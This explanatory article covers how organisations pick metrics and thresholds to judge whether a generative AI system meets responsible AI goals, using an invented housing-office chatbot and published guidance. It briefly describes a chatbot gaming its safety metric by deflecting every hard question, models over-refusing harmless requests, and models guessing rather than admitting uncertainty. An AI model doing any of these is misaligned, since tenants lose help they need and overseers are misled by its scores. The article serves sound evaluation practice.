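# Choosing metrics and criteria for judging whether a generative AI system meets its responsible AI goals

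## Goals, metrics and criteria, and who sets and checks them

A generative AI system is a model that produces text, images or other content, together with its instructions, data sources, filters and interface. Organisations that build such systems usually adopt responsible AI goals, which are commitments about how a system should behave or affect people. Common goals are safety, fairness, truthfulness, privacy and human oversight. To judge whether a system meets them, developers must choose what to measure, how to measure it and what result is good enough. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, told a workshop that measurement choices shape what qualifies as a risk, how severe people consider it and how they evaluate possible remedies (National Academies, *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight*, 2025).

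An invented housing office wants a chatbot to answer tenants' questions about benefits and repairs from official guidance, in about 200,000 conversations a month. A supplier provides the language model. The office adds written instructions, a searchable store of the guidance, a filter that blocks certain content, and a chat window with a button that transfers the tenant to a member of staff. The office sets five goals. The chatbot should be safe, so that tenants who rely on it are not harmed. It should be fair, serving tenants equally well whatever their language, disability or background. It should be truthful, which for this office means faithful to current guidance. It should keep tenants' personal details private. Staff should oversee it and be able to step in, correct an answer or switch it off.

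### From a goal to a decision

Safety can't be counted when it is stated like that, so the developers must first define a concept, the abstract thing they want to measure. They choose "harmful advice" and define it as an answer that, if a tenant acted on it, would put someone at risk of injury or cause the tenant to lose a home or a benefit. Telling a tenant who smells gas to book a routine repair meets this definition, but an answer that is merely curt does not.

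Next they need a metric: a defined quantity with a stated numerator, denominator and scoring rule. The developers write 1,000 test questions, put each one to the chatbot once, and give the answers to a scorer, the person, program or AI model that decides whether one output counts as a failure. The metric is then

harmful-advice rate = answers judged harmful ÷ answers scored

Four harmful answers in 1,000 give a rate of 0.4%. To act on that figure, the housing office needs a criterion, which is a rule that turns a measurement into a decision. Suppose the rule is to release the chatbot if the rate is no higher than 0.5%, and otherwise to fix it and test again. The threshold is 0.5%, so the chatbot passes. If the test questions resemble real ones and each conversation contains one question, a 0.4% rate across 200,000 conversations a month means 800 pieces of harmful advice. No formula can determine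 whether that is acceptable, so the office has to make a judgement about tenants' welfare.

A metric also simplifies what it measures. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a study of measures for responsible AI, gives the example of height in centimetres as a simplified indicator of a person's size. Height leaves out breadth and weight, which matter much more when sizing a coat than a door frame. The harmful-advice rate is also incomplete, because its definition covers harm from what the chatbot says but not from what it leaves out. Suppose the developers, anxious to pass, instruct the chatbot to answer every difficult question with "please contact your housing officer". The scorers would find nothing harmful in that reply, and the rate would drop to zero. But a tenant who needs to know tonight whether she must answer an eviction notice by morning would not find out.

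Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, warn about exactly this confusion. People who take the metric for the thing it measures lose the ability to ask whether the metric is appropriate, or to tell it apart from the original goal. The warning comes with a reference to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. (A caution for anyone who goes on to read the framework: its "evaluation criteria" are aspects of an output such as correctness or fluency. Those are concepts, in the sense of "harmful advice", and have nothing to do with the office's rule for release.)

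The evasive chatbot's perfect score lacks validity, the degree to which a metric measures what its users take it to measure, for the purpose at hand. The problem is common. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the example of claims about a model's mathematical reasoning that rest on a test of how accurately it answers maths problems. Readers further from the test have even less information about what it measured. A commentary in Corporate Compliance Insights describes managers who see a passing result and assume that someone has dealt with the risk, without asking what passed.

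People sometimes narrow a goal to what they know how to measure. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, to check for disparate effects by race, ethnicity and sex. Alex Givens, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told the National Academies workshop that advocates who asked why the audits left out disability were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research complained at the same workshop that people usually measure what is easy to measure, whether or not it matters most. She argued that some information about a potentially serious risk is far better than none. The housing office will also be tempted to measure what is easy. A short program can count leaked phone numbers, but finding out whether tenants with learning disabilities come away understanding their rights takes interviews.

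Using more than one metric is a partial remedy. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Define success criteria*, part of an Australian standard for AI in government, requires agencies to select metrics appropriate to the system and advises them to combine several complementary ones, because a single metric can create false confidence. It also warns that irrelevant metrics cause false alarms. If the housing office had measured the share of questions the chatbot actually answers alongside its harmful-advice rate, the evasive version would have failed.

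### Why a generative system is harder to judge than a classifier

A classifier is a model that sorts things into fixed categories. If the housing office wanted one to mark repair requests as urgent or routine, a caseworker could label 1,000 old requests, and a program could count how often the model agreed with her. Wallach's early work on testing was of this kind, Ray reported in *Measurement is the key to helping keep AI on track*, a Microsoft article of September 2024. She checked whether a model found the cats in a picture or transcribed the exact words. With generative AI, she has moved on to what she calls "fuzzy human concepts", such as fairness and psychological safety.

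The difference lies partly in the form of the answer. Carro and colleagues distinguish closed-ended tasks, in which the system picks from a set of options, from open-ended ones, in which it produces something new. For example, a tenant might write that her boiler has been off for three days and she has a baby. A good reply might give the emergency repairs number, explain how to get temporary heaters, or ask whether the flat has any other heating. These replies have almost no words in common, so no answer key can list every good reply, and a scorer has to use judgement. Conversations are even harder to score because the right answer can depend on earlier messages. If the tenant mentioned her age in her first message, a later statement about benefits may be correct for most people but not for her.

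The same question can also get different answers. A language model usually picks each next word, or piece of a word, at random from a range of likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely ones. The chatbot may give the right appeal deadline nineteen times and a wrong one the twentieth. A tester who asks once and marks the answer "correct" would miss the error. According to NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future international standard, evaluations of AI systems in general will often reveal tendencies or likelihoods rather than definite measures.

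The developers also need to be clear about what they are testing, because the model is only one part of the system. If the store of guidance holds last year's benefit rates, even an excellent model will repeat them accurately and mislead the tenant. If the filter blocks every message that mentions violence, a tenant who asks to move away from a violent partner gets no reply, however well the model would have answered her. The supplier's published test scores cover neither case, because the supplier tested the model without the office's guidance, filter or instructions. Carro and colleagues therefore want evaluators to specify, along with the model's name and version, the operational context: the interface, the settings, the extra tools and any limits on use.

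Evaluators still often test only the model. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind told the National Academies workshop that an empirical review of evaluation practice had found mostly model-centred tests. Engineers in other fields manage complexity by splitting a system into parts, testing each part and then testing the connections between them. According to NIST, this works poorly for AI because models behave so unpredictably that it is hard to reason about their effect on everything built on them, and because different people hold the relevant knowledge. The supplier understands the model but has little idea how tenants will use it, while the housing office understands its tenants' use but knows little about the model. Parts that work well in a test may also behave differently when people interact with them in other ways. Results can become outdated as well. A truthfulness score from before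 a change in benefit rates does not show whether the chatbot gives the new rates correctly.

### Who decides and who checks

Because so much rests on judgement, it matters whose judgement it is. Four groups share the work.

| Group | What it decides | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, who build the system | How the system works; which metrics to propose and how to compute them | Whether each new version does better or worse on those metrics |
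| Responsible AI team, staff who set the organisation's responsible AI requirements | Which goals apply to a project and what evidence it must supply | Whether the project meets the requirements |
| Challenge team, people outside the building team whose task is to dispute its choices, assumptions and evidence | Which choices to contest | Whether the evidence supports the developers' conclusions |
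| Red team, people or programs that try to make the system fail, as an adversary or a careless user might | Which failures to look for and by what means | Whether the system fails under pressure, and whether the metrics register it |

In the housing office, the developers propose the harmful-advice rate as a metric. The responsible AI team replies that the fairness goal calls for separate results for tenants who write in other languages. A member of the challenge team asks why none of the 1,000 questions comes from a tenant facing eviction. Someone on the red team poses as a tenant's former partner and tries to get the chatbot to reveal the tenant's new address. A senior manager, rather than any of these people, decides whether to release the chatbot. This is in line with NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), which gives executive leadership responsibility for decisions about risk and calls on organisations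 to document everyone's roles and lines of communication. The Core is the central part of a voluntary US framework for managing AI risk, which NIST is now revising.

Microsoft says it divides the work in a similar way. According to Ray, the company's red team, researchers, product and policy teams, and customers identify risks. Wallach's group then defines each risk and measures its extent. Other teams build the fixes, and Wallach's group, rather than the teams that built them, measures again to see whether they worked. Leaders use the results to decide whether and when a system is ready.

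Developers should help choose a system's metrics because they know it best, but problems arise when they are also the only judges of those metrics. They have a launch date to meet, and failing a metric can delay it by weeks. They also share the assumptions that went into the test. If they all write in complete sentences, they will probably write the test questions that way too, and not notice that they have left out the tenant who types "no heating 3 days baby help". NIST recommends that regular assessments involve internal experts who were not front-line developers, independent assessors, or both, because independent review can mitigate internal biases and conflicts of interest. *Audience* (2023), another chapter of the same NIST framework, calls it best practice to keep the people who build and use a model separate from those who verify and validate it.

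NIST's *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks* says that the people who verify and validate a system should ideally also be different from those who test and evaluate it. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it meets the needs of its intended use. If a chatbot's specification requires it to cite official guidance in every answer, and it does, it passes verification. It still fails validation if tenants cannot understand the passages it cites, and a tester who has spent months checking citations may be slow to notice that problem.

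One drawback of separation is that outsiders know less about the system and need time to learn it. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University also told the National Academies workshop that cost is a significant barrier to evaluation of any kind. A housing office is unlikely to employ four teams, but NIST's wording allows internal experts. A benefits adviser and a data analyst from another department could therefore serve as the challenge team for a few days, provided that neither helped to build the chatbot and both can report their findings to the senior manager.

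Organisations use these names differently. Microsoft's measurement group does work that the table splits between developers and the responsible AI team. NIST observes that some common uses of "red teaming" in AI conflict with one another and with the term's meaning in other fields. The definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation are also still open. NIST requested comments on them in August 2026, when it released *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft method for building tests around an organisation's own objectives. Readers therefore learn little from "the red team approved the system" unless they are also told who was on the team, what they tried and to whom they reported.

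### Why the choice belongs in the design stage

Official guidance favors working out how to judge a chatbot before building it. According to NIST, testing work can begin as early as design, when evaluators plan tests to match the design requirements. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2025), which announced its AI standard in July 2025, places the selection of metrics in the design stage, before any work on data. At the National Academies workshop, Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University urged developers to work with domain experts, before building a tool, to define success and decide how to measure it. He said that frontline workers and community members rarely get real influence over measurement, even when a project invites them in, and that this leads to misleading evaluations.

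To measure truthfulness, the housing office needs a record of each answer and the passages of guidance the model was given when it produced that answer. To measure oversight, it needs a record of when a tenant pressed the button for staff and when a person replied. If the developers do not build the system to store this information, nobody can recover it later. Storing it also creates a record of tenants' problems, which affects the privacy goal, so the office has to decide early what it keeps, for how long and who may read it.

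Raters, who do the scoring, also take time to find. Someone who knows the rules should judge whether an answer about benefits is harmful, and tenants, including those who read little English, should judge whether it is clear. NIST's *Measure*, a chapter of the playbook that accompanies the framework, advises that human subjects in an evaluation should reflect the population in the context of use, and that organisations should follow research requirements such as informed consent and compensation. An office that starts looking for raters only two weeks before launch will probably have to use whichever colleagues are free.

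Choosing metrics before the chatbot is built also reduces the temptation to pick whichever gives the better result. Suppose a typical answer contains four factual statements, 97% of statements are correct, and errors are independent of one another. The share of answers with no errors is then 0.97⁴, or about 89%. Both figures are accurate, but a team that has already seen them and is close to launch will find respectable reasons to report the 97%. A team that chooses between "correct statements" and "error-free answers" before the chatbot exists has to base its choice on what tenants need, and a tenant who acts on a whole answer needs all of it to be right. NIST advises organisations to document how they selected their metrics, including those they considered and did not use, and to record any identified risk they will not measure, with the justification. The challenge team can then use this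 record to find the 89% and ask about it.

Developers also choose their first metrics before they have seen any real conversations, so some of those metrics will turn out to be irrelevant. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends that agencies re-evaluate their metrics throughout a system's life, and Bogen spoke at the workshop of the need to balance consistent measurement against measures that can evolve as understanding improves. Formal procedures for design-stage decisions exist to manage this. Developers who change a metric should at least record the date and the reason, and score the same answers under both the old and the new definition. Otherwise, if the failure rate falls because the new definition is narrower, the chatbot will appear to have improved.

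## Turning a goal into something that can be measured

A chatbot's failure rate can fall because the chatbot improved or because someone defined failure more narrowly. To tell which happened, people have to be able to read the definition and dispute it. Social scientists have worked on such definitions for more than fifty years, because they also measure things that nobody can observe directly and that people understand differently, such as democracy or media bias. In 2001 the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier described a procedure for turning such an idea into a number. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapted it to generative AI in *Position*.

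### From a broad idea to a count

The procedure has four levels. The background concept is the full range of meanings people might give a term. Evaluators pick one of these meanings and write an explicit definition, called the systematized concept, which has to connect the term to something a person can observe. Measurement instruments are the tools for applying the definition, such as instructions for scorers, scoring programs and the formula that combines the scores. The measurements are the numbers these instruments produce.

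Wallach and colleagues work through the example of text that demeans social groups. As a background concept, this covers every social group and every idea of what it is to demean someone. The evaluators narrow it by choosing groups, say women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Then they choose a definition, and the paper borrows one from earlier research: text with dehumanising or offensive associations, or text that otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity. Two careful readers could still disagree about whether a given sentence threatens somebody's dignity, so the evaluators have to go further. Researchers in fields such as sociolinguistics often identify demeaning text by particular linguistic patterns, including these:

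- equating a group with an animal
- advocating animal-like treatment of a group
- equating a group with an inanimate object
- noting qualities in a group that are like those of an inanimate object
- equating a group with a disease or disorder

A reader can find these patterns and count them. Each pattern becomes an indicator, a variable whose value is the number of times the pattern occurs in one output. If n₁ is the number of times an output equates a group with an animal, n₂ the number of times it advocates animal-like treatment, and so on down the list, then

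extent of demeaning text in one output = n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄ + n₅

An output that twice calls people over 40 "old dogs" and once calls them "dead wood" scores 3. The total for a set of outputs is the sum of their scores.

The evaluators now have a full definition, but they still need a way to count the patterns it describes. If people will do the counting, the evaluators must decide who. Sociolinguists are good at spotting the patterns, and members of the groups may notice things that outsiders miss. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, are probably cheapest but may need more training. All of them need written guidelines that define each pattern, with examples and counterexamples, and the evaluators need a pilot study to find where the guidelines are confusing. The evaluators can then collect a set of outputs and score it.

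They also have to question the result, a step that Wallach and colleagues call interrogation and divide into seven kinds of validity. If the five patterns leave out common slurs, for example, the definition is at fault, and better training for the scorers would not fix it. If the scorers overlooked "old dogs" because the guidelines contained no example like it, only the guidelines would need work. The main advantage of the four levels is that they separate disputes about the definition from disputes about the scoring. People who couldn't follow an argument about scoring software can still discuss whether slurs belong in the definition, and they may be the people the slurs target.

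The formula is also open to argument. It adds up occurrences, so three clichéd comparisons of disabled people to furniture count for more than one sentence proposing to put them in cages. The evaluators could give the patterns different weights, but they would then have to decide how much worse one is than another, which depends on what the patterns mean.

The paper argues for this method and illustrates it, but does not compare measurements from teams that used the four levels with those from teams that did not. The method is also slow, and the paper acknowledges that evaluators do not always follow the levels in order, since cost and feasibility often force them to go back and revise the definition. Still, a team that skips the definition makes the same choices anyway, in the scorers' instructions, where few people will look for them.

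### The amount, the instances and the population

Defining the concept does not settle how much of it to look for, or where. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities, Risks*, written by many of the same Microsoft researchers, propose stating every measurement task in one form:

measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]

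For an AI maths tutor, the task might be to measure the average (amount) performance (concept) on standardised test questions (instances) from the Korean university entrance exam in maths (population).

Their longer example concerns ChatSearch, an invented search engine that answers in conversation. A red team has found that it can produce stereotypes, and the product team wants to know how serious the problem is. The task is to measure how prevalent stereotyping is in ChatSearch's responses to user queries from typical interactions. If the product team sampled the red team's attempts, it would vastly overestimate the prevalence, because the red team was trying to provoke stereotypes and most users are not.

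The choice of instance also affects the count. A scorer will find nothing wrong with the response "Yes, they usually are" on its own, but may find a stereotype when reading it with the question. For the amount, Chouldechova and colleagues want evaluators to name the quantity they want to estimate, such as the share of all typical responses that contain a stereotype, before choosing a statistical method to estimate it from a sample. Evaluators can then calculate how uncertain the estimate is, and correct it if the sample differs from the population in a known way.

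The paper acknowledges that its template does not help anyone decide which measurements are worth making or what decisions the results should inform. A housing office could fill in all four slots correctly and still measure something trivial, such as how often its chatbot says good morning.

### Defining materially wrong advice

The housing office's truthfulness goal is that the chatbot stays faithful to current guidance. The background concept is much wider. People might also call a chatbot untruthful if it sounded certain without grounds, misled a tenant by leaving something out, or faithfully repeated mistaken guidance. The office cannot check all of this, so it settles on "materially wrong advice", meaning advice that departs from the guidance in force that day on a matter a tenant would act on. It also records what it will not check, such as whether the guidance is correct.

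"A matter a tenant would act on" is still too vague to score. The developers and a benefits adviser read through old enquiries and find four kinds of mistake that cause most of the trouble. Each kind includes obvious cases and cases that sensible people disagree about.

| Error | Clear case | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong eligibility | The chatbot tells a working tenant that only unemployed people can claim a benefit, but the guidance allows both to claim | The chatbot tells a tenant that she qualifies, but her savings are just over the limit, so she applies and the office turns her down |
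| Wrong deadline | The guidance allows one month to appeal, and the chatbot says two | The chatbot says 28 days |
| Wrong amount | The benefit is £84.60 a week, and the chatbot says £62 | The chatbot says £84 |
| Missing referral | Water is running through a tenant's light fitting, and the chatbot offers the routine repair form without the emergency number | The chatbot gives the main switchboard number, and staff there can transfer the call |

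Missing referrals are in the list because the harmful-advice rate does not cover omissions.

The office turns the four errors into four indicators, each with the value 1 if an answer contains that error and 0 if it does not. It counts an answer as materially wrong if any indicator is 1, rather than adding the indicators together as in the demeaning-text example. The office wants to know what share of answers are bad, and a reply that gives a tenant both a wrong deadline and a wrong amount is one bad answer. It also keeps the separate indicators because different errors need different fixes. Wrong amounts may mean that the store of guidance is out of date, while missing referrals may call for new instructions to the model.

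The office can settle the borderline cases in at least two reasonable ways. Under a "departure" definition, any difference from the guidance on eligibility, deadlines, amounts or required referrals is a failure, so all four borderline cases count. Under a "loss" definition, a difference is a failure only if a tenant could lose money, a right or urgent help by relying on the answer. At first sight, none of the borderline cases meets this definition. For example, the tenant with too much in savings has wasted an afternoon, and the tenant who expects £84 will receive £84.60.

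Suppose scorers apply both definitions to the same 1,000 answers, half about benefits and half about repairs, and find no answer with more than one error.

| Error | Failures under the departure definition | Failures under the loss definition |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong eligibility | 8 | 5 |
| Wrong deadline | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong amount | 11 | 4 |
| Missing referral | 5 | 4 |
| All materially wrong answers | 30 | 15 |

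The same chatbot answers have a failure rate of 3.0% under one definition and 1.5% under the other. Scaled up to a month's conversations as before, those rates correspond to 6,000 and 3,000 wrong answers. If the release rule allowed a failure rate of up to 2%, the chatbot would fail under the first definition and pass under the second.

The departure definition is easier to apply. A scorer compares the answer with a passage of guidance and doesn't have to predict what the tenant will do next, so different scorers will probably agree more often. It also picks up small errors that may be signs of a larger fault. However, it gives seven trivial errors about amounts more weight than two wrong deadlines that could each make somebody miss an appeal.

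The loss definition is closer to what the office cares about, but scorers have to imagine the tenant's circumstances, and they can easily get this wrong. They may judge the 28-day answer harmless because a tenant who follows it will appeal in time, and overlook that a tenant who reads it on the twenty-ninth day may give up an appeal she still has the right to make. The office could have scorers apply the departure definition to every answer and separately mark which failures could cause a loss, then report both figures. It would still have to decide, before seeing either figure, which one its release rule uses.

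Stated in the form that Chouldechova and colleagues recommend, the task is to measure the share of materially wrong answers among the chatbot's replies to tenants in an ordinary month. The right answer can depend on earlier messages, so each instance given to the scorer should include the conversation up to that point, the reply, and the guidance that applied on the day.

The population is harder, because before launch there are no conversations to sample. The office does have records of past calls and emails. Suppose they show that only 20% of enquiries concern benefits and 80% concern repairs, whereas the test contained equal numbers of each. Under the departure definition, the 500 benefits answers contained 25 failures (the wrong eligibility, deadlines and amounts), which is 5%. The 500 repairs answers contained five missing referrals, which is 1%. Reweighting these rates to match the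 real mix gives

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%

The same answers under the same definition produce 3.0% for the test set and 1.8% for the expected population. The lower figure is the better estimate for an ordinary month if people ask the chatbot the same sorts of questions that they ask on the phone. They may not, because a tenant might type a question that she would be embarrassed to ask a housing officer. The office can learn what tenants will ask the chatbot only by letting them use it.

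### What published procedures ask developers to decide

Several public bodies have published procedures for this step, and they agree that evaluators should start from the purpose of the evaluation rather than from the available tests. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the four stages of NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate". This sequence, from objective to definition to measurement to questioning, is close to the one that Wallach and colleagues describe. Evaluators put the system through what NIST calls Events and Tools, which yield data on Blocks, and the Blocks relate to the concepts that the organisation wants to measure. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026.

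NIST's draft sets no standard list of tests, which Marks, a consultant on governance and risk, considers a strength. He still expects pressure to turn the draft into a checklist. He suggests that anyone relying on an evaluation ask what the organisation was trying to learn, why it chose these measurements, what assumptions affected the results and what it did not test. The housing office could answer all four questions from its written definition, and would list the accuracy of the guidance itself among the things it did not test.

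More detailed instructions come from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of ten governments and government bodies, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. Its *Best Practice*, published in July 2026, advises outside evaluators who run automated tests of language models to establish first why they are evaluating. They should then define what they are measuring in precise, operational terms, state what the definition excludes, and identify any components so that they can measure each separately. Finally, they should consider whether the test measures what they defined, and give reasons for their choice of tasks and metrics. The office's four error types are components in this sense. A single truthfulness score would not show that a chatbot had improved on amounts but got worse on referrals.

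The network also warns that automating scoring can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. A program can instantly compare "£84" with "£84.60", but judging whether a worried message about damp and a baby's cough should have led to a referral takes more thought. An office that automated scoring before writing its definitions might well end up measuring only wrong amounts. The network therefore advises evaluators to treat automation as a separate decision and to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

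Much of this builds on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced a draft known as AI 800-2 in January 2026. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method, which people use to compare systems. The draft has three groups of practices: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March 2026, and in July the network's document still cited the draft rather than a final version.

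Both documents are of limited use to the housing office. They deal mainly with automated tests of a model's capabilities, and the network explicitly excludes tests of how a system tends to behave, as well as advice on building new tests or interpreting results. The office wants to know how its chatbot tends to behave, and public benchmarks are unlikely to contain its repair rules. It can still follow the documents' practice of defining what to measure before choosing a test.

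In December 2024, the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) launched a generative AI version of its responsible AI toolkit, designed for whole projects. *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (CDAO, 2024) describes it as a set of assessments and tools to help project leaders follow the department's guidance on generative AI. Teams set out operational, functional and technical requirements, record their worries about the project as "statements of concern", and answer questions about metrics in stage 3.1.

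A housing office could use the same structure. Its operational requirement might be that a tenant with an appeal deadline learns the right date without waiting for an officer. The matching functional requirement would be that the chatbot takes dates only from current guidance and shows the passage, and the technical requirement would specify how often the date must be right. A statement of concern might read: "A tenant who believes a deadline is later than it is could lose the right to appeal." Developers can derive a metric directly from that statement, the share of deadline answers that give too late a date. They can also see that an average over all answers would not address the concern. However, a team that starts from concerns will write down only the ones it already has.

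The toolkit's standing is now unclear. In January 2026 a strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, ordered CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with a new understanding of "responsible AI". Under this approach, the department is to avoid models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and to buy AI services on terms that permit any lawful use. The memorandum also states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that the memorandum does not mention the ethical use of AI. The memorandum does not mention the toolkit either, and in July 2026 the toolkit could still be downloaded from the web page for CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*, a unit that speeds up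 AI adoption.

A new goal still has to be defined before it can be measured. The memorandum gave CDAO 90 days to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" and make them a primary criterion for buying models. Objectivity is a very broad background concept. One evaluator might count factual errors on politically sensitive subjects, while another might compare how often a model refuses requests from the left and from the right. The same model could come first on one benchmark and last on the other. The memorandum does not specify which kind of objectivity to measure, so whoever writes the benchmark will be making that policy decision.

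Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to test them before putting them on the market or into service. Providers must use metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance and that suit the system's intended purpose. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. A chatbot that told caseworkers which tenants qualify would probably be high-risk, while one that only explained guidance probably would not.

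Under the original Act, this duty would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Providers should therefore take the date from the current consolidated text of the Act rather than from older summaries.

Providers will find few thresholds to copy. Of the 791 measures of responsible AI that *Measuring What Matters* collected from research papers, only 213, or 26.9%, had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of those papers discussed what threshold would be appropriate. Most of the papers appeared before late 2023, so the review has little information on measures designed for the newest generative systems. But its explanation that a tolerable level of failure depends on who uses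 the system and for what still applies. The law can therefore require a provider to choose a threshold without being able to specify what it should be.

### Who should take part in the definition

Developers can't decide what counts as materially wrong advice from their knowledge of the system, because the answer depends on what happens to tenants. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (Candello, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how one group chose its metrics. The researchers, most of them at IBM, were building a "mitigator", a small model that rewrites another model's answer to remove harmful content. They held a one-hour online workshop with seven people: three human–computer interaction researchers, two project executives and two software developers.

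The participants worked with three imagined characters, an end user, a developer of the mitigator and a project leader. In separate groups, they wrote down what each would ask about the mitigator's output, and then they turned the questions into metrics. For example, "Does the mitigator effectively address the risks/harms mentioned?" became a metric called competence. At a later session the team voted for a final set of five metrics: fairness, faithfulness, relevance, competence and business utility. Starting from questions is a good idea because it makes it easy to spot and drop metrics that don't help answer any of them.

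The weak point is the mix of participants. The researchers say their wider team included experts in ethics, but they list no ethicist or end user among the seven participants. Specialists in human–computer interaction spoke for the users. Kenneth Holstein's complaint that frontline workers and community members rarely influence measurement applies here, even though these researchers tried harder than most.

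Fifty-seven people then used the metrics to judge the mitigator's rewritten answers, and they cared about some qualities the metrics did not cover. They marked answers down for typos, poor punctuation and sarcasm, and several linked these flaws to whether they could trust the answer. Relevance mattered most to them. One participant said that an answer's fairness was no help if it did not address the question. Some participants also confused relevance with faithfulness, which here meant preserving the sense of the original answer. That is not surprising, because the workshop participants defined the metrics with phrases like "free from favoritism" or "the meaning was preserved" and gave no observable indicators for them.

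The results behind the average scores also varied widely. When judging competence, participants preferred the rewritten answer 66% of the time, but that figure came from only three examples, and the preference ranged from 98% on a question about moral values to 9% on one about patriotism. A different choice of examples could have made the mitigator look much more or much less effective.

All 57 participants worked for the same multinational company and 49 had experience with AI, so they were hardly typical users either. Because Candello and colleagues did not compare their workshop with another way of choosing metrics, the study cannot show whether including end users would have produced a better list. It does show that the participants noticed things that a group of specialists had missed despite working carefully.

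The housing office could hold a similar workshop with a developer, a benefits adviser, someone from the responsible AI team, the manager who will use the results, and at least two tenants, one of whom reads little English. The organiser could hand out a dozen sample answers, including the four borderline cases, and ask each person to mark the failures alone before anyone speaks. People find it easier to judge an example than to define truthfulness, and marking alone keeps the manager's opinion from swaying the others. The group can then go straight to discussing the answers they disagreed on.

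Recording each disagreement, the decision and the reason for it would be better than taking a vote, in which the staff would always outnumber the tenants. It would also help to add the disputed answers to the scorers' guidelines as examples. If the developer thinks the 28-day answer is harmless but a tenant explains that she would have read it on day 29 and given up, the office has learned something about its definition that scoring would not have shown.

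## Which measurements suit which goals

Once the housing office has defined materially wrong advice, it can count instances of it to measure one of its five goals. The other four goals need metrics too, and these should come in pairs, so that a trick that improves one metric, such as the evasive chatbot's refusal to answer, makes the other visibly worse.

The office must also choose whether to measure harm per answer, per conversation or per tenant. Suppose 0.4% of answers are harmful, each conversation contains five answers, and each tenant has six conversations a year. If errors are independent, 1 − 0.996⁵, or about 2%, of conversations contain a harmful answer, and 1 − 0.996³⁰, or about 11%, of tenants receive at least one during the year. A supplier would rather quote the 0.4% than the 11% a tenants' association would prefer. In practice errors cluster. A tenant with an unusual tenancy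 may get the same harmful answer every time she asks, so errors affect fewer than 11% of tenants but affect those tenants repeatedly.

### Safety

Safety needs two metrics, and the natural unit for both is the answer. One is a harmful-output rate, such as the office's harmful-advice rate. The other is

false-refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ harmless requests made

To measure how often a chatbot refuses harmless requests, the developers need a separate set of requests that sound dangerous but are not, such as "How do I kill the mould in my bathroom?" or a request for help moving away from a violent partner. Questions about bin collection would not reveal the problem, because even an extremely cautious chatbot would answer them all.

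There is good evidence that models that do well at refusing harmful requests tend to do badly at answering harmless ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) put questions from 56 public benchmarks to 53 models and found this pattern in how the benchmarks ranked them. The researchers also tried to predict a model's results on pairs of benchmarks from a single underlying trait. This worked worse for refusal paired with over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) than for any other pair of concepts. An office that chose a chatbot by one combined safety score could not tell whether it refused mainly harmful requests or many harmless ones as well.

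Neither rate measures how serious a failure is. Advice to ignore a gas leak counts the same as advice that costs a tenant a week's benefit, so the office should read the worst answers as well as count the failures.

### Truthfulness

The obvious metric for truthfulness is accuracy:

accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions asked

Accuracy treats a wrong answer and an honest "I don't know" alike. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, argued that this encourages models, and the laboratories that train them, to attempt every question. The company's own benchmark of factual recall, in fields such as law, health and business, therefore has a second metric. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* calls it the hallucination rate. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right:

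guess rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

In autumn 2026 this rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Astra came second for accuracy on the same benchmark, so high accuracy does not show that a model will decline to answer when it would otherwise be wrong. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model, seems similar to Astra. It got 79% of the questions right and had a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it answered about 12% of the questions wrong, more than half of the 21% it did not get right.

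A low guess rate can mislead too. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had one of the lowest rates on the list, at 8%. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, Model A gets 80 right and 10 wrong and declines 10, so its guess rate is 10 ÷ 20, or 50%. Model B gets 40 right and 15 wrong and declines 45, so its guess rate is 15 ÷ 60, or 25%. Model B looks more honest, but its users would get more wrong answers and half as many right ones. The two rates are hard to compare because each is calculated only over the questions that model didn't answer correctly.

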